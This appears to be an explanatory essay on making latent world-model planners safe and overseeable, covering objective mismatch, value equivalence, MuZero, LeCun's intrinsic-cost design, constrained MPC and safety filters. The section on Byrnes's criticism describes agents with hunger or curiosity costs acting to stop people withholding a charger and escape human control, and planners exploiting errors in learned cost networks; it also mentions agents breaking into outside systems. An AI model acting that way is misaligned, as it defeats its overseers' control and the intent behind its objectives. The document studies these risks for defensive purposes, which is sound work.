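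The overseer can also measure how much the value function affects the agent's decisions. Suppose the cart's planner looks only two steps ahead. The costs of those steps total 0.80 for plan B and 0.96 for plan C, so B leads by 0.16. If $V$ then predicts a further cost of 0.5 after B and 0.2 after C, the totals are 1.30 and 1.16, and the planner chooses C instead. Only the difference between the two values affects the ranking, so a large value shared by all plans has no effect. An overseer could replace $V$ with a constant in a few hundred logged decisions and count how often the chosen plan changes. If it changes often, the overseer learns little about the agent's choices from testing the predicted steps, and has to test $V$ by letting the agent continue from the plans' final states and adding up the actual costs.

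### Objective mismatch

All these tests assume that the latent state contains what a cost function needs. Whether it does depends partly on how developers trained the world model. They usually train it to predict well and then use it to plan, and these aims can conflict. Lambert and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, call this objective mismatch. Developers train the model to assign high probability to recorded data, without regard to reward, but the controller uses the model to choose actions that earn high reward, so better prediction may not improve control.

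*Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a small model that learns from images and uses its limited capacity on the background rather than on small moving objects. Suppose the ball in a game covers 20 of an image's 10,000 pixels, and a model that leaves out the ball makes an error of 1 on each of those 20. If this lets the model reduce its error on every other pixel by 0.003, its total error falls by about 10, because it saves about 30 on the other pixels and adds 20 on the ball, even though it can no longer play the game.

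*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reviews proposed remedies for objective mismatch and reports that a model's predictive accuracy often doesn't correlate with the quality of the agent's actions. According to *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), developers can often tolerate the mismatch when an agent has a single fixed task, because its model only has to be accurate where the agent usually goes, but the mismatch becomes critical when the environment changes.

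### Value equivalence

One remedy is to train the model only on what the planner will use. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what such a model has to get right. They start from a calculation that many planners repeat when they evaluate a policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions). Given a function $v$ that assigns a number to every state, the Bellman update is

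$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\big],$$

the expected reward for the next step plus the expected $v$ of the state that follows, reduced by a discount factor $\gamma$. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets. They may disagree about everything else.

For example, a robot can reach a door equally fast by passing a table on the left or the right, but passing on the left knocks over a vase and breaks it. The reward depends only on reaching the door. A model that contains no vase gives exactly the right updates, so its training error is zero, but no cost function computed from its latent state can penalise breaking the vase. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) describes the principle as a way to learn models that ignore whatever is unrelated to the task.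 This is an advantage unless the task leaves out something people care about.

Each new policy or function rules out some of the wrong models. In a small world with 10 states, 2 actions and known rewards, the possible models form a space of $9 \times 10 \times 2 = 180$ dimensions. Grimm and colleagues prove that with $m$ policies and $k$ functions, all sufficiently different from one another, the models that remain span at most

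$$10 \times (20 - mk)$$

dimensions. With two policies and five functions, as many as 100 dimensions can remain. With two policies and ten functions none do, and only the true model is left.

According to the theory, developers can make the model keep track of the vase by also training it to predict a function that is 1 when the vase is broken and 0 otherwise. Grimm and colleagues prove that a model that gives the right updates for several functions also does so for any weighted sum of them. An overseer who changes the weights of costs used in training can therefore have some confidence in the model's predictions, at least one step ahead. But a completely new cost may depend on something the model has never represented.

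Developers accept this limitation because value-equivalent training lets a small model perform better. Grimm and colleagues compared it with ordinary prediction in two small games and the cart-pole task, using models of various sizes. Value-equivalent training led to better policies, especially when the models were small.

### What MuZero's model learned

MuZero is the best-known agent of this type, and its model is not even value equivalent. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 80 agents on Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards that each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the game gave. When the actions followed the agent's own policy, the predictions were almost exact over short horizons, but the errors grew with the horizon, which never exceeded the 5 or 10 steps the model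 was trained to predict.

The researchers then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two games. The model predicted rewards less accurately for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also inaccurately evaluated the better policies that the same agent learned later.

To test whether such a model supports planning on its own, He and colleagues replaced the value function at the end of each search path with random continuations inside the model. In some runs they also removed the policy network's suggestions, so the search could go anywhere. This free search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked to some extent, but much worse than the same search with the game's true rules. When the researchers restored the suggestions, planning improved modestly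 on the policy network in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not at all in Breakout. He and colleagues conclude that the policy network keeps the search among familiar moves, where the model is more accurate.

These are small games, and the researchers warn that agents with other training objectives may behave differently. For MuZero, though, the results limit what an overseer can learn by querying the model. The model's prediction of what would have happened under a more cautious plan is unreliable if the agent would seldom choose that plan. Swapping the cost function causes the same problem, because a new cost leads the search towards plans that the agent hasn't practised.

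### LeCun's objective-driven agents

Yann LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes agents with a separate, explicit cost function. The agent's world model learns by prediction, and a module called the intrinsic cost takes the current or predicted state and returns one number for the agent's "discomfort". Engineers write this module, and neither training nor outsiders can change it. It may include terms for damage, low battery charge, dangerous heat, curiosity, and the pain or joy of nearby people. A trainable critic estimates future intrinsic cost, as $V$ does above.

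LeCun's later versions emphasise guardrails, which are costs for things the agent must avoid whatever its task. In August 2025, as The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports, he named submission to humans and empathy as examples. He added many simple rules, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. In the lecture slides *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), the task cost applies to the final predicted state and guardrail costs apply along the way, which amounts to

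$$J = c_{\text{task}}(z_H) + \sum_{k=1}^{H}\sum_i \lambda_i\, g_i(z_k),$$

where $g_i$ is a guardrail cost and $\lambda_i$ its weight. The slides also show a hierarchical planner with guardrails at every level. To travel from New York to Paris, the upper level plans the trip and sets getting to the airport as a subgoal for the level below.

A guardrail of this form works only if its weight is large enough. Suppose the cart's operator adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for reaching the wall. With the braking penalty at 0.1, any $\lambda$ above 0.16 makes plan B the best again. If someone later raises the braking penalty to 1, $\lambda$ must exceed 3.76. Hard constraints, which no other cost can outweigh, avoid this problem.

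The published planners are much simpler than the proposal. The slides present V-JEPA 2, LeWorldModel and DINO-WM as steps towards the design. DINO-WM, for example, uses Meta's pretrained image features and picks actions by how close their predicted outcome is to a target state. The slides report no experiments with guardrail costs.

LeCun still makes much the same case for the design. At an event in Seoul in October 2026, he asked how anyone could make sure a system acts safely if it can't predict the consequences of its actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). The cart's ranking of plan C shows that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of safety.

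### Byrnes's criticism

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that the intrinsic cost is the hard part of LeCun's design and the part it describes most briefly. He goes through every passage on it and first objects to the terms for pain, hunger and curiosity. Hunger would make a capable agent want a charged battery, which gives it a reason to prevent people from withholding the charger. Pain and curiosity give it similar reasons to escape human control. Byrnes argues that removing these terms wouldn't be enough, because many useful goals have the same effect.

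Byrnes's second objection is that nobody knows how to write the terms that are supposed to make the agent kind. The paper gives only a few phrases, so he fills in a plausible procedure. People label video frames by how happy the humans in them look, a network learns to predict the labels, and engineers freeze this network inside the cost module. The design then relies on two generalisations:

- the frozen network has to score situations unlike any that people labelled;
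- the critic has to estimate the future cost of plans unlike any the agent has tried.

The planner makes both harder, because its search tends to find a network's mistakes. In one of Byrnes's examples, the agent edits a film until some odd texture makes the network's output indicate extreme happiness.

A commenter replied that the cost module would read the world model's latent state rather than raw video. Byrnes accepted that this might ease the first generalisation problem but not remove it, and pointed out that because the encoder keeps learning, the meaning of the latent state can change while the cost function stays fixed. If retraining made the cart's encoder divide by 20 instead of 10, the unchanged goal of (0.2, 0.2) would represent a cart 4 metres from the wall instead of 2. The commenter suggested slowing or freezing the world model's learning between versions, which would help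 but would also prevent the agent from learning during use.

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a longer reply from the same month, proposes adding an "Altruism Controller" to the design. It concedes that the result wouldn't be provably safe, but argues that the same is true of training language models with human feedback. This is a fair point about the alternatives, but it doesn't show that the proposed costs would work.

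LeCun seems not to have answered Byrnes directly, and his recent statements don't address either generalisation problem. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), James Manyika of Google said to him that search needs an objective and that scientists may not know theirs. LeCun replied by explaining how a machine could be curious. He also expects people to remain the "boss" of AI systems more capable than themselves. In an interview for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he blamed badly built test environments for recent incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". If he is right, the incidents show how much harm an agent can do when its instructions leave something out.

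Research since 2023 supports part of Byrnes's argument. Some of the planners that Tian and colleagues tested exploited errors as he described, although the errors were in the world model rather than the cost function. Byrnes also considered penalising unfamiliar plans, but expected this to cripple the agent's ability to learn and invent. MuZero shows a mild form of that trade-off, since its policy network keeps the search accurate but also close to what the agent already does. The prediction that such agents would try to escape human control is untested because no existing latent planner is capable enough.

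LeCun's design looks workable for a robot with a few measurable hazards, such as heat, force or distance from a person. Engineers can write cost functions for these hazards, test them on staged outcomes and give them large weights. A cost function for "submission to humans" would instead need a learned model to judge situations that nobody has labelled, and no one has shown how to build one that a strong planner can't exploit. Byrnes does see an advantage in designs of this kind, because developers know where the world model and the value function are stored and what each does, even if they can't interpret the numbers in either.

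## The planner: building constraints into the search for a plan

A guardrail cost protects people only while its weight is large enough to outweigh the other costs. Engineers who use model predictive control (MPC) have long been able to give the planner limits as well as costs, so that it chooses only among plans that respect the limits. Under some conditions, they can prove that the machine will never break a limit. The proofs depend on how wrong the dynamics model can be and, in a latent planner, on whether anyone can express the limit in terms of the latent state.

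### Penalties, soft constraints and hard constraints

A constrained planner solves

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} J \quad \text{subject to} \quad z_{k+1} = f(z_k, a_k), \quad g(z_k, a_k) \le 0, \quad z_H \in S_f.$$

$J$ is the total cost, as before. The constraint function $g$ is positive when a state or action breaks a limit, and $S_f$ is a set of states where every plan must end.

Suppose the cart has to stay at least 1 metre from the wall. Its distance from the wall is $5(x + y)$, so $g = 1 - 5(x + y)$. Plan C ends at (0.2, −0.2), where $g = 1$, so the planner discards it whatever the weight on braking. A hard constraint like this one differs from a penalty, such as the one on braking, which the planner trades off against other costs.

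A soft constraint has a limit, as a hard one does, but lets the planner exceed it at a price. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, give the usual form. Each constraint gets a slack $\varepsilon \ge 0$, the amount by which the plan may exceed the limit:

$$g(z_k, a_k) \le \varepsilon_k, \qquad J_{\text{soft}} = J + \lambda_1 \sum_k \varepsilon_k + \lambda_2 \sum_k \varepsilon_k^2.$$

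The linear term can remove a violation entirely if its weight is large enough. Suppose a planner minimises $(x - 2)^2$ and $x$ should not exceed 1. With only the quadratic term, $\lambda_2 = 9$ gives $x = 1.1$ and $\lambda_2 = 99$ gives 1.01, and some violation remains however large $\lambda_2$ is. With only the linear term, $\lambda_1 = 1$ gives 1.5, but any $\lambda_1$ of 2 or more gives exactly 1. Schoellig and colleagues note that in convex problems, where every local optimum is also a global one, a large enough $\lambda_1$ gives the same answer as the hard constraint whenever some plan can satisfy it. The weight needed depends on the other costs, as it did for the cart's guardrail. Planning problems with neural networks are rarely convex, so this result usually doesn't cover them.

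### Keeping a safe plan available

Two seconds into plan C, the cart is 2 metres from the wall and moving at 4 metres per second. It still meets the 1-metre limit, but even with full braking it will reach the wall within the next second. A planner that looks only two steps ahead could therefore accept two seconds of coasting and then have no plan that meets the limit. Gruene (2013) points out that the controller is then no longer well defined, because the optimisation that should produce the next action has no solution.

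A planner is recursively feasible if having a permissible plan now guarantees that it will have one at the next step. Engineers usually achieve this with a terminal safe set, the $S_f$ above. Every state in the set respects the limits, and a known, simple behaviour keeps the system in the set from then on. For the cart, $S_f$ can contain the states in which it stands still at least 1 metre from the wall, and the behaviour is to do nothing. The standard argument goes like this:

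1. The planner has a plan $a_0, \dots, a_{H-1}$ that respects every limit and ends in $S_f$.
2. The agent executes $a_0$. If the model is exact, it reaches the predicted state $z_1$.
3. The remaining actions $a_1, \dots, a_{H-1}$ still respect the limits and still lead to $S_f$.
4. Adding one step of the known behaviour keeps the system in $S_f$ and makes the plan $H$ actions long again.

The planner can therefore use the rest of its old plan plus one safe step at every later decision. For example, Plan B (0, −2, −2) stops the cart 4 metres from the wall. After the first second of coasting, the planner can still use −2, −2, 0 if it finds no better plan.

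Requiring a plan to end in a safe set can make the agent more cautious than necessary. For example, a three-step planner that has to end at a standstill rejects the plan 0, −1, −2 because the cart needs one more second of braking to stop on its mark. A four-step planner can include that second. As *Data-driven tube-based stochastic predictive control* (2021) explains, if the system can reach the set from a state in some number of steps, it can also do so in one more, so a longer horizon never rules out a starting state. If it has enough room, the cart can stop from 2 metres per second in one step, from 4 in two and from 6 in three.

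A larger terminal set also helps. For the cart, it could include moving states from which the cart can still stop in time. *A New Contraction-Based NMPC Formulation Without Stability-Related terminal Constraints* (2016) limits speed in this way in an example, so that the available brakes can prevent a violation.

The argument proves that a permissible plan exists, but a sampling planner might not find it. PlaNet, for example, could miss it because it starts every search from scratch. A constrained planner that reuses its previous plan, as TD-MPC2 does, could always include the shifted plan among its candidates.

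### Leaving room for model error

The argument fails at its second step if the model is wrong. Constraint tightening deals with this by holding the plan to stricter limits than the real system has to meet. Consider a system with a single number as its state,

$$x' = x + u + w,$$

where $u$ is the action, $w$ is a model error of at most 0.1 in either direction, and $x$ may not exceed 1. The planner predicts a path as if $w$ were zero. After $k$ steps, the real state can be $0.1k$ above the prediction, so the planned state may be at most $1 - 0.1k$.

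Now suppose the agent also corrects its course as it goes. If the real state is above the planned one by some amount, the agent lowers its action by half that amount. This halves the old error before a new one of up to 0.1 arrives, so after $k$ steps the total is at most

$$0.1\,(1 + 0.5 + \dots + 0.5^{k-1}) = 0.1 \cdot \frac{1 - 0.5^k}{1 - 0.5} < 0.2.$$

| Step | Highest planned state without feedback | With feedback |
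|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.850 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.825 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.813 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.806 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.800 |

Without feedback, the planner can use only half the range after five steps and has to plan for zero or below after ten. With feedback, the bound stays slightly above 0.8. But the corrections can be as large as 0.1, so the plan has to leave that much of the action's range unused.

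The states that the system might reach around the planned path form a tube. If the whole tube stays within the limits, so does the real system. *A nonlinear model predictive control framework using reference generic terminal ingredients* (2019) uses the same formula with a general factor $\rho$ in place of 0.5. The formula works without feedback for systems whose neighbouring paths converge on their own. *Robust contraction-based model predictive control for nonlinear systems* (2025) also leaves feedback out of its predictions, so its planner optimises only the actions, not a correction rule as well.

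Tightening also makes the argument for recursive feasibility work again. The old plan kept its second state at or below 0.85. At the next decision, this becomes the first state of the shifted plan, where the limit is 0.9. The error the agent has just made is at most 0.1, and feedback halves it to at most 0.05 by the time the system reaches that state, so the state is at most 0.85 + 0.05 = 0.9. The system must also stay in the terminal set despite errors. *Data-driven distributionally robust MPC for constrained stochastic systems* (2021) requires the known behaviour to keep it there whatever disturbance occurs.

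A fixed error bound makes the agent equally cautious everywhere. *Dynamic Constraint Tightening for Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Racing via Contraction Analysis* (2026) instead has the planner predict the size of the tube along with the car's motion. The tube widens where the engineers assume the model is less reliable and narrows again afterwards, so the car gives up speed only in those places.

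### Accepting a small probability of failure

Planning for the worst error at every step is wasteful if large errors are rare. A chance constraint lets the plan fail with a small probability $\delta$:

$$P\big(g(z_k, a_k) \le 0 \text{ for all } k\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Planners usually turn this into a tighter limit on the average prediction. Suppose $w$ follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, the errors are independent and there is no feedback. After five steps, the total error has a standard deviation of $0.05\sqrt{5} \approx 0.11$. For a 5% risk at that step, the margin is 1.645 standard deviations, or 0.18, so the planned state can go up to 0.82 instead of 0.5. To keep the risk over all five steps below 5%, the planner can allow 1% at each step, which lowers the limit at step five to 0.74.

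However, a rare large error can leave the system in a state from which no plan meets the tightened limits. *An Improved Constraint-Tightening Approach for Stochastic MPC* (2014) therefore adds a worst-case condition on the first action alone, so that a permissible plan exists at the next step whatever the error. *Constraint-Tightening and Stability in Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2015) lets the engineer compromise by limiting the probability that the shifted plan will fail.

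### What learned models change

*Learning-Based Model Predictive Control* (Hewing, Wabersich and colleagues, 2020) surveys how engineers combined MPC with machine learning before latent planners became common. Most of the research used recorded data to improve the prediction model. In some studies, engineers used machine learning to determine the costs and constraints, and in others they used MPC to keep a separate learned controller within limits, as a check outside the planner.

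*Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control* (2011) uses two models. A learned model predicts how well each plan will perform, while a simpler model with a stated error bound is used to check that the plan is safe. If the learned model is poor, the machine performs badly but stays within its limits. A latent planner that works from camera images usually has no such simpler model, because nobody has written down equations for its latent state.

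Schoellig and colleagues show how a model's uncertainty can be used to set safety margins. In their example, a simulated car crosses hilly ground with a speed limit of 0.6. It learns the shape of the ground with a Gaussian process, a method that gives a standard deviation with each prediction. The planner keeps the predicted speed plus $\beta$ standard deviations below 0.6. With $\beta = 0$, the car broke the limit. With $\beta = 2$, it stayed within the limit but performed worse on its task. Adding measurements from a stretch of ground missing from the original data recovered some of the lost performance. In a companion example, the researchers gave such a model wrong assumptions about the ground, and it made wrong predictions with small standard deviations. Margins based on those standard deviations would be too small.

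Each formulation therefore assumes something different about the model's errors:

| Formulation | What has to be true of the errors | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraints, no tightening | There are none | The limits always hold |
| Worst-case tube | None ever exceeds the stated bound | The limits always hold |
| Chance constraint | They follow the stated distribution | The limits hold with the stated probability |
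| Limit on average cost | They don't distort the average predicted cost | Violations stay within a budget on average |

Schoellig and colleagues say that reliably estimating the uncertainty of neural networks is an unsolved problem, and that worst-case sets are often too conservative to be useful.

### A learned constraint in a latent planner

With a latent planner, there is also nobody who can write down $g$, because a rule such as "keep the gripper below 9 centimetres" has no obvious formula in terms of the latent state. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) learn the constraint from images and then build a tube around the latent plan. They start from LeWorldModel but make the latent state much smaller, which makes it practical to compute tubes. In the constrained tasks, the state has 5 or 12 numbers, plus the change in each since the previous frame.

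The method has four parts.

1. *The constraint.* The researchers render images of allowed and forbidden situations, which the simulator labels. They then train a small classifier on the frozen encoder's output. It gives each latent state a score $m(z)$, positive for allowed states. Conformal prediction sets a threshold $\eta$ that new forbidden images should exceed only with a chosen small probability.
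2. *The prediction error.* Conformal prediction on recorded transitions also gives an ellipsoid around each predicted state that should contain the actual next latent state with a stated probability.
3. *The plan and its feedback.* The planner chooses the actions and the correction rule together, using a technique called system level synthesis, and works out the resulting tube. At every step the planned state has to satisfy $m(\bar z_k) \ge \eta + \tau_k$, where $\tau_k$ covers the width of the tube.
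4. *Familiar states.* The tube also has to stay within a region that covers about 90% of the calibration states.

To get a failure probability of at most $\delta$ over $T$ steps, the method allows $\delta/T$ at each step. Nath and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the latent state then stays in the tube for the whole horizon with probability at least $1 - \delta$.

They tested the method on three simulated tasks, with 35 pairs of start and goal for each. An arm with two joints had to reach a pose without bending its second joint into a forbidden range. A second arm had to carry a cube with its gripper below 9 centimetres. In the third task, two arms had to carry a rope over a bump on a table. The table gives the percentage of runs that stayed safe, followed by the percentage that also reached the goal:

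| Planner | Joint limit | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 54 / 54 |
| Constraint, no tube | 100 / 97 | 31 / 28 | 69 / 61 |
| Constraint and tube | 100 / 100 | 94 / 94 | 100 / 89 |

In the cube task, the constraint alone usually failed, and most of the improvement came from adding a margin for model error. The margin added less than a tenth to the planning time, which was between 0.36 and 0.65 seconds per step. The result is encouraging for overseers because the unconstrained planner lifted the cube too high in every run, and the researchers corrected this without retraining the world model. An overseer could likewise add a rule after a developer has finished training, provided the encoder has kept the information the rule depends on. Mootz and colleagues showed that this is not certain even for a hazard in plain view.

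The proof supports these results less than the paper's title suggests. For the rope task, Nath and colleagues calibrated the prediction errors with a failure level of 0.4. Even if this level covers a whole ten-step plan, the theorem guarantees only a 60% chance of staying in the tube. The planner did much better, with 35 safe runs out of 35, but that result is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 8%.

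The theorem also assumes that the errors the planner encounters are exchangeable with those in the calibration data. That data came from recorded demonstrations, so the assumption can fail when the planner selects its own plans. The classifier has the same weakness, since the planner may find forbidden states that the classifier mistakenly accepts. Keeping the tube among familiar states reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

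The guarantee covers one planning horizon at a time. The method has no terminal safe set, so the planner may not find a permissible plan at the next step. To save time, it also runs only one round of its main optimisation per decision, so the plan may not satisfy the constraints exactly. The experiments with real robot arms, which moved a rope, used only the unconstrained planner. *Pixels to Proofs* is good evidence that a tube makes a latent planner safer in simulation, but it doesn't yet give an overseer a reliable failure rate for a real robot.

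### Learning a limit from experience

An earlier approach needs no labelled images because the agent learns from its own mistakes. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) extends the Dreamer agent with a second signal, a safety cost that the simulator issues whenever the robot hits something it should avoid. The world model learns to predict this cost alongside the reward. The agent must keep its average cost per episode within a limit, which is a weaker requirement than avoiding every collision.

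One version plans at run time with a constrained form of the cross-entropy method. It estimates each candidate plan's safety cost over a whole episode by assuming the robot continues in the same way. For example, if a ten-step plan has a predicted cost of 0.02, its estimated cost for a 1,000-step episode is 2. If enough candidates are below the limit, the planner ranks those by reward. Otherwise it ranks all the candidates by safety cost and keeps those with the lowest.

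As with PlaNet, the planner may never have checked the plan behind the final action. This could matter when the safe plans differ widely. If half of the best plans steer left around a post and half steer right, their average goes straight into it. Rolling out the final plan and applying the same cost check would catch this, as long as the model predicts the collision.

SafeDreamer brought the safety cost close to zero in five navigation tasks with camera input. A version that trains an actor and doesn't plan at run time had a 94.3% lower cost than comparable earlier agents at similar reward. The planning version earned more reward when obstacles moved, while the trained actor was better at a task that required precise pushing.

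Huang and colleagues also tested a planner that used the true simulator instead of a learned model. It struggled to stay safe among moving obstacles, which they attribute to its short horizon and its lack of any estimate of later costs. Perfect predictions are therefore not enough if the planner doesn't account for what happens after the plan ends. Some versions of SafeDreamer add a learned estimate of future safety cost. This estimate serves the same purpose as a terminal safe set, but without a proof of safety. Learning it also requires collisions, which are acceptable in a simulator but often not elsewhere.

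### When no plan satisfies the constraints

Even a recursively feasible planner can fail to find a permissible plan. An error may exceed the assumed bound, a person may step in front of the robot, or the search may miss a plan that exists. A planner with only hard constraints then returns nothing when the agent most needs an action. The agent can continue with the shifted old plan if the model still holds and only the search has failed, but that plan may also be unsafe if the situation has changed.

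Soft constraints give the planner an answer in either case. Suppose the cart is 2 metres from the wall and moving at 4 metres per second. The planner's model predicts that coasting for the next second would break the 1-metre limit by 3 metres, and that full braking would break it by 1. With a large enough weight on the slack, the planner brakes. SafeDreamer switches to the plans with the lowest safety cost for the same reason. The slack is also useful to an overseer because, unlike most numbers in a latent planner's log, it has a fixed meaning. Any value above zero means the planner expects to break a limit.

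When a plan can't satisfy every limit, someone has to decide which ones to relax. Industrial controllers typically treat a valve's physical range as a hard limit and some limits on temperature, pressure or product quality as soft. Engineers can rank the soft limits by importance. The controller first minimizes violation of the most important one, then keeps that violation at its minimum while it does the same for the next, and so on.

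Ranking constraints can give a different result from adding up weighted violations. Suppose a disturbance leaves a plant with two options. The first keeps the pressure within its limit but lets purity fall 5 points short. The second exceeds the pressure limit by 1 bar and falls only 1 point short on purity. If a bar and a point have equal weight, the totals are 5 and 2, so the controller chooses the second option. If pressure ranks above purity, it chooses the first, and would do so however far purity fell.

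A latent planner could use the same procedure, but only if each limit has its own learned score. Nath and colleagues trained one classifier per task, and Huang and colleagues used a single safety cost. If one score covers both hitting a person and scratching a table, the planner can't prioritize the person's safety when it has to break a limit. An overseer who wants that priority has to ask for separate labels before anyone trains the classifier.

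## Safety filters: checking each action before it is carried out

A safety filter checks each action the planner proposes before it reaches the motors, and either passes it on or replaces it with a safer one. Unlike building constraints into the search, adding a filter doesn't require changing the planner. *Safety with Agency* (2025), which develops a filter for racing drivers, describes the task as monitoring continuously and intervening only when necessary to prevent a catastrophic failure.

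A filter only has to check whether failure can still be avoided after the next action. It can do this without information about the plan's purpose or why the planner preferred it. Checking the action against a rule isn't enough because, as *Human-AI Safety* (2024) points out, an action that breaks no constraint now can lead to a state from which nothing can prevent a failure. The cart was in such a state two seconds into plan C, when it was still outside its 1-metre limit but unable to stop in time.

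### A simple controller behind a complex one

Control engineers developed this arrangement for software that was too complicated to verify. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presents Simplex, a technology from Carnegie Mellon University for safely changing control software while the machine keeps running. Lui Sha, one of its developers, described the general idea in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). As Crenshaw (2008) summarises it, the system switches between a complex, high-performance controller and a simple, high-assurance one, combining the abilities of the first with the safety of the second. If a command might take the system out of the region where the simple controller can stabilise it, Simplex rejects the command. Otherwise it carries out the complex controller's command.

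The Boeing 777 applies the same principle. Its normal flight-control software is sophisticated and specific to the aircraft, and a secondary controller based on the simpler control laws of the older 747 backs it up.

Engineers now often call this approach run-time assurance. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), methods for verifying a new kind of controller have historically arrived years or decades after the controller itself. With a filter, engineers can focus on verifying the filter and the backup, and use the new controller in the meantime. This is attractive for latent planners, but only if the check is simpler than the planner. A brake, for example, is much easier to verify than a network with hundreds of thousands of numbers in its latent state.

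### Backup policies and recoverable states

The simplest filters rely on a backup policy $\pi_b$, a fixed behaviour such as full braking. From a state $x_0$, the backup produces a path $x_{i+1} = f(x_i, \pi_b(x_i))$. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of failures and $\mathcal{T}$ a set of safe resting states that the backup never leaves. The recoverable set contains every state from which the backup reaches $\mathcal{T}$ within $H$ steps without a failure on the way:

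$$\mathcal{C} = \{x_0 : x_0, \dots, x_H \notin \mathcal{F},\; x_H \in \mathcal{T}\}.$$

The filter accepts an action if the state it leads to is in $\mathcal{C}$, and otherwise applies the backup. If the system starts in $\mathcal{C}$, it stays there whatever the planner proposes, because the filter accepts only actions that lead to recoverable states, and the backup takes the next step along a path already known to end safely.

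Suppose the cart's planner is so faulty that it proposes coasting every time. The backup is full braking, and coming within 1 metre of the wall counts as a failure.

| Second | Distance and speed | After coasting | Could the cart then stop in time? | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 m, 4 m/s | 6 m, 4 m/s | Yes, at 4 m | Accepts |
| 1 | 6 m, 4 m/s | 2 m, 4 m/s | No | Brakes |
| 2 | 4 m, 2 m/s | 2 m, 2 m/s | Yes, at 2 m | Accepts |
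| 3 | 2 m, 2 m/s | 0 m, 2 m/s | No | Brakes |

The cart comes to rest 2 metres from the wall, although the planner never proposed braking.

The example assumes that the filter knows the cart's exact position. If its camera image were one second old, the filter would still place the cart at 10 metres at second 1 and accept the fatal coasting. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, therefore calls for fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, and enough lead time to cover delays in sensing and switching. It also calls for rules on when the planner gets control back. Without them, a filter can alternate between the planner and the backup, as it does in the table.

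### Reachability, barrier functions and predictive filters

A fixed backup can make a filter too cautious. A car that could swerve around an obstacle doesn't have to stop for it, but a filter whose only backup is braking will refuse any action that requires a swerve later. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability considers every possible way of escaping. It starts from a margin function $\ell$, which is negative in a failure, and computes a value $V$ from the safety Bellman equation:

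$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\; \max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

$V(s)$ is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. Taking the maximum selects the best action, and taking the minimum keeps the lowest margin, so a later recovery can't cancel out a failure. If $V$ is negative, the system will fail whatever it does.

For the cart, $\ell$ is the distance to the wall in metres, minus 1. At 2 metres from the wall and 4 metres per second, $\ell = 1$, but even the best available action takes the cart to the wall, where $\ell = -1$. So $V = \min\{1, -1\} = -1$, and the filter blocks any action that leads to this state. At 6 metres and the same speed, $V = 3$, because full braking stops the cart 4 metres from the wall. The same calculation gives the replacement action, which is the one whose next state has the highest $V$.

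The traditional method solves the equation on a grid of states. With 100 grid points per variable, a system of three variables needs a million points and a system of six needs a trillion, so the method is infeasible for a latent state.

A filter can also correct actions with a control barrier function $b$, which works like the barrier function that Lutkus and colleagues used for latent states. If the state changes at the rate $f(x) + G(x)u$, where $u$ is the action, the filter solves

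$$\min_u \|u - u_{\text{nom}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla b(x) \cdot \big(f(x) + G(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha\, b(x).$$

The filter chooses the action closest to the proposed one, $u_{\text{nom}}$, that doesn't let $b$ fall too fast. For example, take a cart that can change its speed instantly, with $b$ equal to its distance from the wall in metres minus 1, and $\alpha = 0.5$. The cart can approach the wall at up to 2 metres per second when it is 5 metres away, 1 metre per second at 3 metres, and not at all at 1 metre. If the planner asks for 3 metres per second at 5 metres, the filter reduces this to 2. The cart slows down gradually, whereas a switching filter does nothing until the last moment and then brakes as hard as it can.

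The hard part is finding a suitable $b$. A cart with ordinary brakes can't slow down fast enough to obey the rule above. If its brakes reduce its speed by 2 metres per second each second, $b$ can be the distance minus 1 minus $v^2/4$, where $v$ is the speed and $v^2/4$ is the stopping distance. There is no such formula for the requirement "don't spill the contents of this bag".

A predictive safety filter looks for an escape plan at each step. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) describes the filter as a function that takes the current state and the desired action of any controller, and returns the action to execute. In its basic form, it solves

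$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{H-1}} \|u_0 - u_d\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1} = f(x_k,u_k),\quad g(x_k,u_k) \le 0,\quad x_H \in S_f,$$

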